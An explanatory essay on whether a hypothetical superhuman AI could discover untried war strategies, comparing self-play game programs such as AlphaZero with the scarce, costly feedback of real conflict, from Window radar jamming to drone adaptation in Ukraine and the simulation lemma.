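# Testing untried strategies in real conflict: how far scarce feedback limits a superhuman agent

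## How do game-playing programs find new strategies, and why might war be different?

In self-play, a program learns by playing a game against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play is a kind of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned partly by playing against itself. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, built a backgammon program that reached expert level through self-play and used some unorthodox but effective strategies. Since 2017 self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players, or the best older programs, at Go, chess, shogi and several games with hidden information.

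A chess program can test an unfamiliar opening by playing it a few thousand times, but a government cannot test a war plan that way. A plan with no record of use against the kind of opponent it targets is an untried strategy. A trial is one attempt at a strategy whose outcome somebody can observe, and feedback is what an agent learns from a trial about how well the strategy worked. A government gets few trials in war, so it also gets little feedback. The feedback bottleneck is the limit on learning that arises when trials are few, costly, slow or irreversible.

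The bottleneck matters for forecasts about a superhuman agent, a hypothetical AI system that reasons and plans better than any person or human organisation. If such an agent could practise for war the way game programs practise, it might enter one with strategies that no general had thought of. Otherwise, it might have to guess as generals do, perhaps only somewhat better. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on how the game programs found their strategies.

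### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe its training in enough detail to follow step by step.

The core of the program is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a board position and returns **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The designers set the adjustable numbers randomly at first, so the network's first outputs are meaningless and its first games are close to random play.

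Before each move, the program uses the rules of the game to search possible continuations from the current position, playing out 800 per move during training. The search favours moves that it has visited little, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to positions with a high *v*. The number of visits to each move then gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because the search looks ahead. The program draws its move from **π** and does the same for the other side until the game ends and the rules determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.

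Then comes the learning. The program adjusts the network's numbers *θ* so as to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from what the search found. The third only keeps the numbers from growing too big. The adjusted network plays the next games, and its better judgement improves the searches, which give it better targets to learn from. AlphaZero went through 700,000 of these adjustments for each game it learned. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and in a later match of 100 games it lost none.

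### Where the new strategies come from

The program can find good strategies through this loop without identifying them in advance, but it has to keep trying unusual moves. Otherwise, a move that the network rates as hopeless would get few visits, and the program would be unlikely to discover if it was good. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of every search. To make play more varied in training, they also had the program pick moves in proportion to their visits, whereas in matches it picks the most visited move.

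Most of the unusual moves lose. A lost game uses a little computing time and slightly lowers some probabilities. Occasionally one of these moves wins, so the search visits it more often, **π** rises, **p** follows, and later games build on the change. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the program is always tested against an equal. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that in self-play the opponent immediately uses any small discovery against the player that made it.

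An example with invented numbers shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose that one odd plan in a million is any good, and that each game tries one. A program that plays 44 million games would find about 44 good plans. A general who tried an odd plan in each of fifty campaigns would have one chance in 20,000 of finding a good one by luck. Generals do not pick plans at random, so the comparison overstates the program's advantage. Much of the dispute about superhuman agents is over how far good judgement can replace a large number of attempts.

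AlphaZero rediscovered much that humans already knew. It independently found each of the twelve openings that humans play most, and played them often in training. The same process also produced an aggressive style that was new to experts, who marvelled at it.

### How much practice the programs had

Other programs used variations of this method. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II from human games and in a league of competing programs. It ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) presents OpenAI Five, a team of five computer players that played the professional team OG at the video game Dota 2. The newest agent plays Generals.io, an online game in which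 two players raise armies on a grid, see only the cells around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Figures for the amount of practice are available for some of these programs. Two of the figures below come from the lead developer's own account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026). The one for AlphaStar comes from a trade publication, HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster*.

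| Program | Game | Practice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million games in 9 hours | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million games in 12 hours | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million games in 34 hours | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | About 200 years of play in 44 days | HotHardware |
| First Generals.io agent | Generals.io | 142.56 million samples | Straka |
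| Second Generals.io agent | Generals.io | 260 billion timesteps in 7 days | Straka |

The AlphaZero figures are reliable. The AlphaStar figure is less reliable because DeepMind (2019) had announced an earlier version of the program that January, and HotHardware may have conflated the two. The 260 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the technical paper. The paper's settings imply about a million game turns per training round on four processors, or 41 billion turns by round 39,000, the last for which Straka and colleagues give a comparison. Counting each turn once per player makes that 82 billion. The order of magnitude is still informative. An average self-play game lasts about 730 turns, so 41 billion turns would be some 56 million games, not far from AlphaZero's total for chess. A person playing ten games of chess a day would play about 180,000 in fifty years.

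The two Generals.io agents are the nearest thing to a test of how the amount of practice affects play, because the same developer built both for the same game. The first learned to imitate 16,320 games between strong humans, which put it at about 150th on the public ladder. Plain self-play then raised it to about 100th, where it stopped improving. It had settled on gathering an army and attacking, and players who knew how to defend could beat it. Straka describes this as a local optimum, in which attacking worked well enough that every small change seemed worse, and the agent had too little practice to find slower, better strategies. He got it into the top 25 through manual changes, mainly adding rewards for holding land, troops and castles. It still won only about a tenth of its games against the best humans.

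For the second agent, he rewrote the simulator to run roughly ten thousand times faster and dropped the human games and the extra rewards. This agent started from random play and reached first place.

The type of network changed too, so that isn't a clean experiment. But a controlled comparison by Straka and colleagues, who trained some agents with the extra rewards and some without, points the same way. The agents with the extra rewards led by 150 points of Elo, a scale of playing strength, after 24 hours and by 90 after 48 hours. Human hints could substitute for practice for a while, but they helped less as the agents practiced more. If that holds outside games, prior knowledge should help most where trials are scarce, as they are for military planners.

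### What the games supplied

All of this depended on some unusual conveniences. The games had exact rules, and AlphaZero was given them in full. It used the rules to work out the position after each move it considered, to tell when a game was over, and to score the result. It needed them in matches as well as in training, because it searched before every move in both.

The designers could restart a game freely and from any position, including easier ones, but a general cannot practise on an easier version of the same war. In Generals.io, an untrained agent making random moves almost never captures the enemy base, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the two bases only two to six cells apart, where random moves sometimes win, and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

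The games also had a clear winner. AlphaZero's only feedback is a single number at the end of each game. Quanta Magazine contrasts this with a self-driving car, whose score is harder to define because the car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and put a proper value on human life. Even with a clear score, separating skill from luck takes many games. The 32–18 result over fifty games of Generals.io would come up by chance about three times in a hundred if the two players were equal.

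The simulator is the convenience that matters most here. A simulator is a program that computes what would follow from an action. People can write its rules, or a program can learn them from data. A learned simulator that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action is called a world model. People wrote the rules of AlphaZero's simulator, and it matched the real game exactly because chess on a computer is still chess. Straka and colleagues tested whether their Generals.io simulator also matched the real game by replaying 10,000 real ranked games in it. It agreed with the game's own engine on every cell of the board after every turn. They had to leave out two weekends when the website had switched on optional map features, because a simulator stays exact only as long as the rules don't change.

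Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, saw a huge difference between having a perfect model of an environment and learning an approximate one, especially when reality is complex.

The skill these programs learn is also narrow. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but each needed its own training, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. An agent that had mastered one simulated war might have to train from scratch for the next.

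### Blind spots in a perfect simulator

Even exact rules and unlimited practice do not guarantee mastery. One counterexample is Nim, a children's game played with a few heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians solved the game more than a century ago. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Both columns have two ones, so the player to move is in a losing position.

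Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps, though they would have expected it to handle fifty or more. They trace the failure to the network, since the simulator was perfect. Neural networks have great trouble learning parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. A chess position with part of the board covered still suggests who is ahead, but a Nim position with one heap covered gives no information about who is winning. AlphaZero improves at chess because its network guides the search and the resulting games train the network. On large Nim boards this cycle never started, because the network's guesses were no better than chance. They could not guide the search, so the games gave the network nothing to learn from.

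The same weakness shows up faintly in chess. Leela Chess Zero, a public program on AlphaZero's pattern, missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after it had examined more than a million positions, and Zhou and Riis say a conventional chess program would typically find it almost at once. They distinguish a champion, who wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in *any* position that can arise. Self-play aims at the first. A champion can get by on steering every game into familiar territory, and that is a fragile sort of strength if an opponent can refuse to be steered. (People have in fact beaten strong Go programs with strange play.)

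The Nim result supports both sides of the question about war. It shows that practice in a simulator can leave an agent unable to handle positions that look ordinary. But humans solved Nim by reasoning, without playing millions of games, and their solution holds for boards that nobody has set up. An agent that reasoned well enough might need far fewer trials than AlphaZero did, at least where there is a theorem to find.

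### Is physics a rule book?

Isaac King and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated whether a superhuman agent could build a simulator of the real world and practise there. Lee had argued in a November article that chess is a poor guide to other problems, because a chess program sees the whole board and can look ahead. Readers objected that programs had also made impressive progress in StarCraft, where much of the map is hidden.

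Hidden information does not by itself prevent a program from mastering a game, provided that the simulator is exact. In Stratego, each player hides the identity of forty pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained by self-play alone that won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. Straka and colleagues note that another group has since reached superhuman play in Stratego.

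King, one of the readers, went further. The real world, he wrote, also follows a set of relatively simple deterministic rules, and we call them physics. On his view a real problem differs from chess only in having many more possible moves. One could then simulate the physical world and train a network on the results, much as DeepMind did. (Physicists usually take quantum mechanics to be random, but nothing in the argument hangs on that.)

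Lee replied in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI. The article cites mileage that the driverless-taxi company Waymo published in 2021, and it predates Waymo's driverless passenger service on freeways. Lee agrees with King up to a point. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and the hand could then work a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. A simulator only has to be close enough to reality for the skill to carry over, but Lee thinks this gets much harder as tasks get more complex, even for Waymo with its billions of simulated miles.

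Lee's main example is a Chinese plan to invade Taiwan. China could model the Taiwan Strait and simulate battles in it, but the model would need a lot of computing power because it would have to cover the behaviour of millions of soldiers and civilians in several countries. China would also need to know the starting position, including how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, whether Taiwan or its allies have weapons that China doesn't know about, what morale is like on each side, and whether American public opinion would favour stepping in. Lee argues that an AI system cannot work out such facts from first principles, and that China cannot hold "practice invasions" to collect them.

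This seems the strongest part of his case, because King's argument falls short even if he is right about the physics. A chess program is given the rules and the exact starting position of every piece, but physics gives a war simulation only the rules. Two simulated invasions could follow the same physical laws exactly and still end differently because one had the wrong number of missiles in a warehouse.

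Lee adds an argument about unforeseen failures, such as a rocket thrown off course by fuel sloshing in its tank. To build a simulator that reveals this fault, he says, engineers would probably have to understand it well enough to avoid it anyway. That looks too strong where the underlying equations are known, because a simulator that computes the motion of liquid fuel could show the sloshing even if nobody had thought of it. The argument is more convincing for things like an army's morale, for which nobody has equations of that quality.

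One reader questioned Lee's examples on different grounds, arguing that destroying things is easier than making them and that disabling vehicles is easier than driving them through traffic. If so, a hostile agent might manage with a cruder simulator than Waymo needs. This advantage may be smaller against an enemy who is trying to stop the agent.

In the comments under the Understanding AI article, a reader who is evidently King replied that the two of them did not disagree very strongly. A superintelligence would still need outside data to inform its simulations, he wrote, but he expected it to run them more accurately and efficiently than human scientists and engineers do now. They differed over how large that improvement would be and how much power over the world it would bring. Both therefore accept that an agent must get some of its knowledge from the real world, but they dispute how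 much it needs and how much use it can make of what it gets.

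## Why does real conflict give so little feedback?

Wars produce the real-world knowledge a simulator needs, but they do so rarely and with terrible loss, and the opponent usually learns from the same events.

### Few wars to learn from

Researchers counting wars commonly start with the Correlates of War project, an academic list of the world's wars since 1816. Its *Inter StateWars Codebook* (2023) classes a war as interstate only if it is between recognised states, which excludes civil wars and wars against non-state groups. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) counts 95 interstate wars in the project's data, or about one every two years worldwide. A planner looking for precedents for an invasion of Taiwan would have to discard most of them.

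The data on the 95 wars are also flawed. Stam and colleagues applied the project's own criteria and found that more than 30% of the wars needed a correction to at least one basic entry: whether the war belonged on the list, who took part, who started it, or how it ended. Political scientists were still correcting some of these records in 2014.

Some kinds of conflict have never happened. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but Japan had none to use in return. Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody can determine the exact human consequences of a nuclear war, even those from causes that scientists understand well, such as blast and fallout.

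### What each trial costs

Armies lose far more than game programs do when they test a strategy. *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Gândul of an analysis by the journalist David Axe, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian lines around the city of Pokrovsk in early November 2025. Mechanised forces attacked under thick fog, which hampers the ordinary cameras on most small drones. They broke through and hastened the collapse of the city's defences. Ukrainian forces then began to replace ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect heat through fog. Russia's average gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to 4 by the end of the year. In December alone, Russia lost 35,000 killed and wounded.

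Even so, the lesson is unclear. Axe credits the thermal cameras with stopping the advance, and he may be right. But the hardest winter in years set in during the same weeks, and the Russian regiments had already been attacking for months. These possible causes overlapped, a problem called confounding, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. A researcher with a simulator could replay December without the cameras. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, points out more generally that taking one action can prevent people from learning what the others would have brought.

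Some trials also cannot be undone. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the US Navy responded with a research programme on decision making under stress. The Navy gained something from the disaster, but the passengers were dead and the captain could not take the decision again. A similar mistake in a nuclear crisis might leave nobody able to do such research.

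### How many trials does a comparison take?

Luck adds to the difficulty, because good plans sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes work. A planner can use statistics to calculate how many trials are needed to tell a good plan from a lucky one, but people guess this number badly. In a 1969 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists what sample sizes they would choose for various experiments. The experts' intuitive answers were wrong, even though two of the group had written statistics textbooks. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to compute the number instead.

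Suppose that an established plan succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 60%. A planner wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. A standard formula for the number of trials of *each* plan is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more careful calculation gives 388, or roughly 390 trials for each plan. Testing both plans would therefore take 780 trials, and at the pace of 1816 to 2007 the world would need nearly 1,600 years to fight that many interstate wars. Any commander would welcome a success rate ten percentage points higher, but he couldn't learn from experience that he had it.

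Large differences show up much sooner. About 20 trials of each plan are enough to distinguish one that works nine times in ten from one that works half the time. If the weaker plan works only one time in ten, fewer than ten trials of each are enough. Scarce feedback therefore hides modest improvements most, and an agent with an overwhelmingly better strategy might discover that it is better after only a few trials.

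Rare disasters are harder to rule out. If a plan's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that it runs *n* times without failing is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. It therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Even 1% is uncomfortably high for a plan whose failure could start a nuclear war, and no government could run the 300 trials.

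Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. An opponent who reacts between trials breaks these assumptions, and the wartime secret of using foil strips to confuse radar shows how quickly this can happen.

### Window

Radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo. A conducting strip half as long as the radar's wavelength also returns a strong echo, so a cloud of them can hide a bomber among false signals. Winston Churchill's memoirs, serialised in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, trace the idea to 1937, when the physicist Frederick Lindemann prompted Churchill to suggest it to a government committee on air defence. British scientists developed it in 1942 under the codename Window. By early 1943, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, tests had shown Bomber Command that it would be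 highly successful.

According to RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, Britain then held back Window, its radar-jamming foil strips, because the German air force might copy them and use them against British radar. The Germans had thought of the same device, which they called Düppel, and held it back for the same reason. Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* adds that neither side was sure the other knew the technique.

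The secrecy protected less than the British thought. In October 1942, the German air ministry called for immediate work on countermeasures, according to *Düppel considerations*, a survey of German wartime records. A German test centre reported on foil jamming the following January. One method under study used the Doppler effect, the change in a radio echo's frequency when the target moves, to distinguish fast aircraft from drifting foil.

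British tests could establish whether Window, strips of foil dropped from aircraft, would jam German radar. A commando raid in February 1942 had brought home parts of a German radar, and later reconnaissance showed that all German sets worked in no more than three frequency ranges. But the tests could not show how soon the Germans would adapt, or how hard they would retaliate with foil of their own. The British could find that out only by using Window, which would also reveal it to the Germans.

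The RAF first used Window, strips of foil that confused German radar, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The crews dropped 92 million strips, according to History Learning Site. Of the 791 bombers, 12 failed to return, compared with about 50 at the usual loss rate of 6%. If each bomber had run that 6% risk independently, the chance of losing 12 or fewer would have been less than one in a hundred million. The bombers shared the same weather and route, so they were not 791 independent trials, but the improvement was still large enough to show in one night. Later raids on Hamburg went equally well for the RAF. The week of bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians.

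The Germans reorganised quickly and stopped steering each night fighter closely from the ground. Some fighters hunted by eye over the burning cities, and controllers sent others to where the foil was thickest, since the bombers had to be nearby. Eleven weeks after the first raid, the Luftwaffe dropped foil over Britain, as the British had feared, but Germany had too few bombers left to gain much from it.

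How successful Window seemed also depended on when it was judged. In August 1943 it looked like a triumph. By early 1944 RAF losses had reached unprecedented levels, and Bomber Command had to withdraw a third of its aircraft from operations. The changes Window had forced on the Germans contributed to these losses, as did their new skill at tracking British bombers' radio emissions. The Hamburg raid had accurately shown how well Window worked against defences new to it, but the Germans changed those defences within weeks.

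Britain may still have been right to use Window, and may even have been wrong to wait. If Window could save about 35 bombers on a large raid, each month of delay also meant losing bombers that it could have saved.

### Luttwak's argument

The strategist Edward Luttwak sets out the general theory of such cases in *Strategy* (2002, first published in 1987). He claims that a paradoxical logic applies at every level of strategy, from state policy to combat tactics. His standard example is a choice between two roads to the same objective, one paved and direct, the other long and rough. A traveller would take the paved road, but in war "a bad road can be good precisely because it is bad" (quoted in Hungarian Conservative), since the enemy may have left it unguarded.

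*The Paradoxes of War*, Reason's review of the book, explains that an army seeking surprise by attacking at night, in foul weather or without full preparation gives up some of its fighting power and hopes to gain more from the enemy's unreadiness than it has lost. The gain does not last. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes Luttwak's view that a course of action tends to evolve into its opposite over time. The more a method works, the more effort the enemy puts into responding to it.

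An example with invented numbers shows what this does to feedback. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Defender guards the good road | Defender guards the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the good road | 30% | 90% |
| Attacker takes the bad road | 70% | 10% |

Suppose the defender has always guarded the good road. Attacks on the bad road succeed 70% of the time, and a long series of them would confirm that figure precisely. Then the defender notices and moves the guard to the bad road, and the next attack there has a 10% chance. The most the attacker can guarantee is a 50% chance, by tossing a coin to choose the road before each attack, which leaves the defender no pattern to exploit.

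An agent that knew all four percentages could work out the coin toss without fighting. In a real war, the attacker isn't given those percentages. Each attack provides a little evidence about one of them, and the defender learns something from it too.

Luttwak's argument does not predict how long a reversal will take, and a side with great superiority can take the obvious route and win anyway. The US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, introducing a study of his book, also asks where the logic of policy fits in if war has a logic of its own. But the basic mechanism is hard to dispute, and it suggests that an untried strategy may be valuable partly because nobody has tried it. An agent might then prefer to use its best idea once, at full scale, and forgo the feedback from a smaller trial.

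### Tactics repeat, campaigns do not

The sample sizes calculated above look out of reach for whole wars, but they are manageable for single weapons. Russia launched nearly 7,500 long-range attack drones at Ukraine in May 2026, according to an analyst cited in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. At that rate, 780 launches take about three days. Drones are even more numerous closer to the front. Ukrainian units claim to have shot down more than 400,000 Russian drones of all kinds since the start of 2026, though no independent data confirm the figure, according to *Atlantic Council*, a summary by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti of an analysis by Mykola Beleskov.

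Both sides quickly use this large amount of feedback. Gândul reports that Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded in the summer of 2025 that they developed new drones and new defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the cycle at a few months, occasionally a few weeks. According to Dagens' *Ukraine’s drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard*, David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, says Ukraine updates the software in its own systems less than a week apart and changes the hardware every few weeks. These estimates cover different things, since a software update is a smaller step than a new kind of drone.

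Russia has repeatedly changed the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that it now builds itself, in response to Ukraine's defenses. Sutea's *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine* traces these changes from October 2022, when the drone was crude, propeller-driven and flew at 185 km/h. When Ukraine jammed its satellite navigation, Russia fitted equipment that resisted jamming. As Ukraine shot down more of the drones, Russia added heavier warheads and cheap foam and plywood decoys. Some decoys now carry small warheads too, so defenders cannot tell in time which ones they can ignore.

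Ukraine's most successful answer was the interceptor drone, a small machine that chases and destroys the Shahed. Defence24's *Race for the skies* describes the competition that launched the effort in April 2024, which asked for interceptors able to hit targets flying at up to 150 km/h. Later models did better, and Ukraine's shoot-down rate for propeller-driven drones peaked at around 95%. Russia then turned to jet engines. The sources all show a steep rise in launches of these faster drones, but their counts differ. Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*, relaying a Reuters report, gives about 450 for June 2026 and 2,850 for August. The Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, in *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*, gives 350 for June and 1,500 for July.

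In early July the Ukrainian military tested a new generation of interceptors designed to counter Russia's jet-powered drones. Several became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and others crashed into fields and forests. Texty.org.ua blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for not anticipating the jets, though Sutea reports that a jet-powered model had already appeared in January. Ukraine had years of feedback, but much of it was about the propeller-driven Shahed, which Russia was ceasing to rely on.

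The same limit applies to programs that learn from the battlefield. Operators steer small drones by live video, and developers can use recordings of these flights to train software that recognises targets. This footage gives developers far more real examples than any general has of campaigns. But the recordings show last season's vehicles, camouflage and drones, so developers have to keep collecting new ones.

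A campaign, unlike a tactic, cannot be repeated under similar conditions. Russia has launched one full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it cannot now try a different opening move against a Ukraine that has not seen the first. The thousands of small tactical trials do not test the campaign as a whole either. Ukrainian commanders can learn within days which interceptor brings down more drones, but they cannot learn from this whether interceptors will decide the war. Beleskov, who thinks highly of interceptors, does not claim that they will.

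This division weakens any simple claim that real conflict gives little feedback. An agent whose side was already at war could test a drone's evasive manoeuvres thousands of times within a month, but it could test a new plan for winning the war only once. Battles and offensives fall in between. They happen often enough for the agent to learn something from them, but they differ so much that comparing them is risky.

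### Kind and wicked environments

Psychological research on how people acquire good judgement bears on what a general can learn from a career. Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. Experience in a wicked environment can be worse than none, because people may become confident in wrong judgements. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often felt that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

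International conflict can work in a similar way. A government that expects a neighbour to be hostile may build up its forces, and the neighbour may arm in response. The government then takes this as proof that it was right, even though its own buildup may have prompted the neighbour to arm.

Kahneman, who had long studied how intuition fails, and Klein, who had long admired experts who get things right, expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both concluded that skilled intuition needs both reliable cues in the environment and prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Klein found that fire commanders, who have both, usually considered only one course of action. They recognised it from more than a decade of fires and checked it by imagining how it would play out. The same commanders may lack that advantage in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage, because they have never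 practised on one.

Kahneman and Klein think warfare passes the first of these tests. They class it with poker, as an activity in which luck matters but the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. They offer this as an example, not a finding, and it seems truer of some parts of war than of others. Artillery's effects on a bridge are regular, but predicting its effects on an alliance five years later is closer to the long-term political forecasting that they consider practically impossible. They cite a study by Philip Tetlock, which took fifteen years to show that highly educated specialists did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

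Commanders of whole campaigns can hardly ever pass the second test, practice with quick and clear feedback, and it would be a problem for a machine too. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and worse in only 8, with no difference in the other 65. They did better largely because they applied weak cues the same way every time. But somebody had to build the rules from a set of similar cases with a measurable outcome, and the rules would stay useful only while conditions did not change much. Campaigns, unlike loan applications, mostly don't meet those requirements.

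Experience in one kind of war may also create false confidence about another. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar, and who often cannot tell where their skill ends. In a much-repeated story from the Pentagon of the 1960s, a general appealed to his military experience while arguing about nuclear plans with Alain Enthoven, a young economist working for the defence secretary Robert McNamara. Enthoven replied that the general had fought no more nuclear wars than he had.

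The retort answers the general's claim to authority, but it doesn't show that Enthoven's own plan was better. The two men could check each other's arithmetic about missiles and targets, but not each other's assumptions about what Moscow would do after the first explosion.

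## How accurate must a simulator be before its verdict on a plan can be trusted?

Enthoven and the general could have run their rival nuclear plans through a simulator, but it would have needed an assumption about how Moscow would react. A small error in that assumption might barely change the result, or it might make the result worthless. How much the error matters depends on how far ahead the plan extends, how many plans the agent compares before choosing one, and whether the same error affects all of them.

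### Small errors in long plans

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It concerns an agent that, at each step, takes an action in its current state, collects a reward between 0 and *R*, and moves to a new state with a certain probability. A plan is a rule that fixes the action for every state.

The value of a plan is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *k* steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the largest possible reward per step is *R*, the highest possible value is *R* + γ*R* + γ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − γ). The agent looks further ahead when γ is larger, roughly 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

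A model of this environment may have wrong rewards and wrong probabilities. Let *e* be the largest error in any reward. For each state and action, the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities of all possible next states is called the L1 distance. Let *d* be the largest such distance. Suppose the model's worst error is to give a battalion a 50.5% chance of taking a bridge when the true chance is 50%. The probabilities of success and failure are then each off by 0.005, so *d* = 0.01.

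The plan's value in the model then differs from its real value by at most

*e*/(1 − γ) + γ*dR*/(2(1 − γ)²)

This is the commonly used form, found for example in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026). It can be derived by adding up the largest possible errors at each step. The reward is off by at most *e*. The misplaced probability is *d*/2, and at worst it replaces a future worth the maximum, *R*/(1 − γ), with one worth nothing. That future starts one step later, so the error is at most γ × *d*/2 × *R*/(1 − γ). Both errors can recur at every later step, and adding up the discounted steps multiplies their sum by 1/(1 − γ).

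With *d* = 0.01 and no error in the rewards, the bound is 4.5% of the maximum value at γ = 0.9 and 49.5% at γ = 0.99. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its errors build up far more over the longer plan. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the contribution of errors in the transition probabilities grows with the square of the horizon, while that of reward errors grows only in proportion to the horizon. A planner should therefore worry more about mispredicting the result of an action than about scoring that result wrongly.

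The bound describes a worst case, in which every error pushes the same way at every step. Even the worst case is milder than the formula suggests, according to Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The usual derivation counts a fresh half percent of misplaced probability at every step, but a simulated war that has already departed from the real one cannot depart from it again. After *t* steps, at least (1 − *d*/2)^*t* of the probability still agrees. With rewards of at most 1, the exact limit is

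1/(1 − γ) − (1 − *e*)/(1 − γ(1 − *d*/2))

The table compares the two limits as shares of the maximum value, for *d* = 0.01 and *e* = 0.

| γ | Steps ahead, roughly | Usual bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 499.5% | 83.3% |

Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches the limit exactly. In one version, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, each step carries a 0.5% chance of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. A military equivalent is a supply line that a simulator treats as permanent, although the enemy has a 0.5% chance each day of cutting it for good. The two versions are nearly identical on any one day, but over 100 days the chance of losing the line is 39%. Something like this worst case could arise wherever a simulator underestimates the chance of an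 irreversible event.

Random errors in the rewards matter much less if they average zero. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that such errors do not bias one standard learning method. They only make its learning noisier, and more simulated runs reduce the noise.

The lemma applies to a single plan chosen in advance. An agent that uses the model to choose its plan can lose up to twice the lemma's bound, because it may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one. At γ = 0.99, the loss could reach 66% of the maximum.

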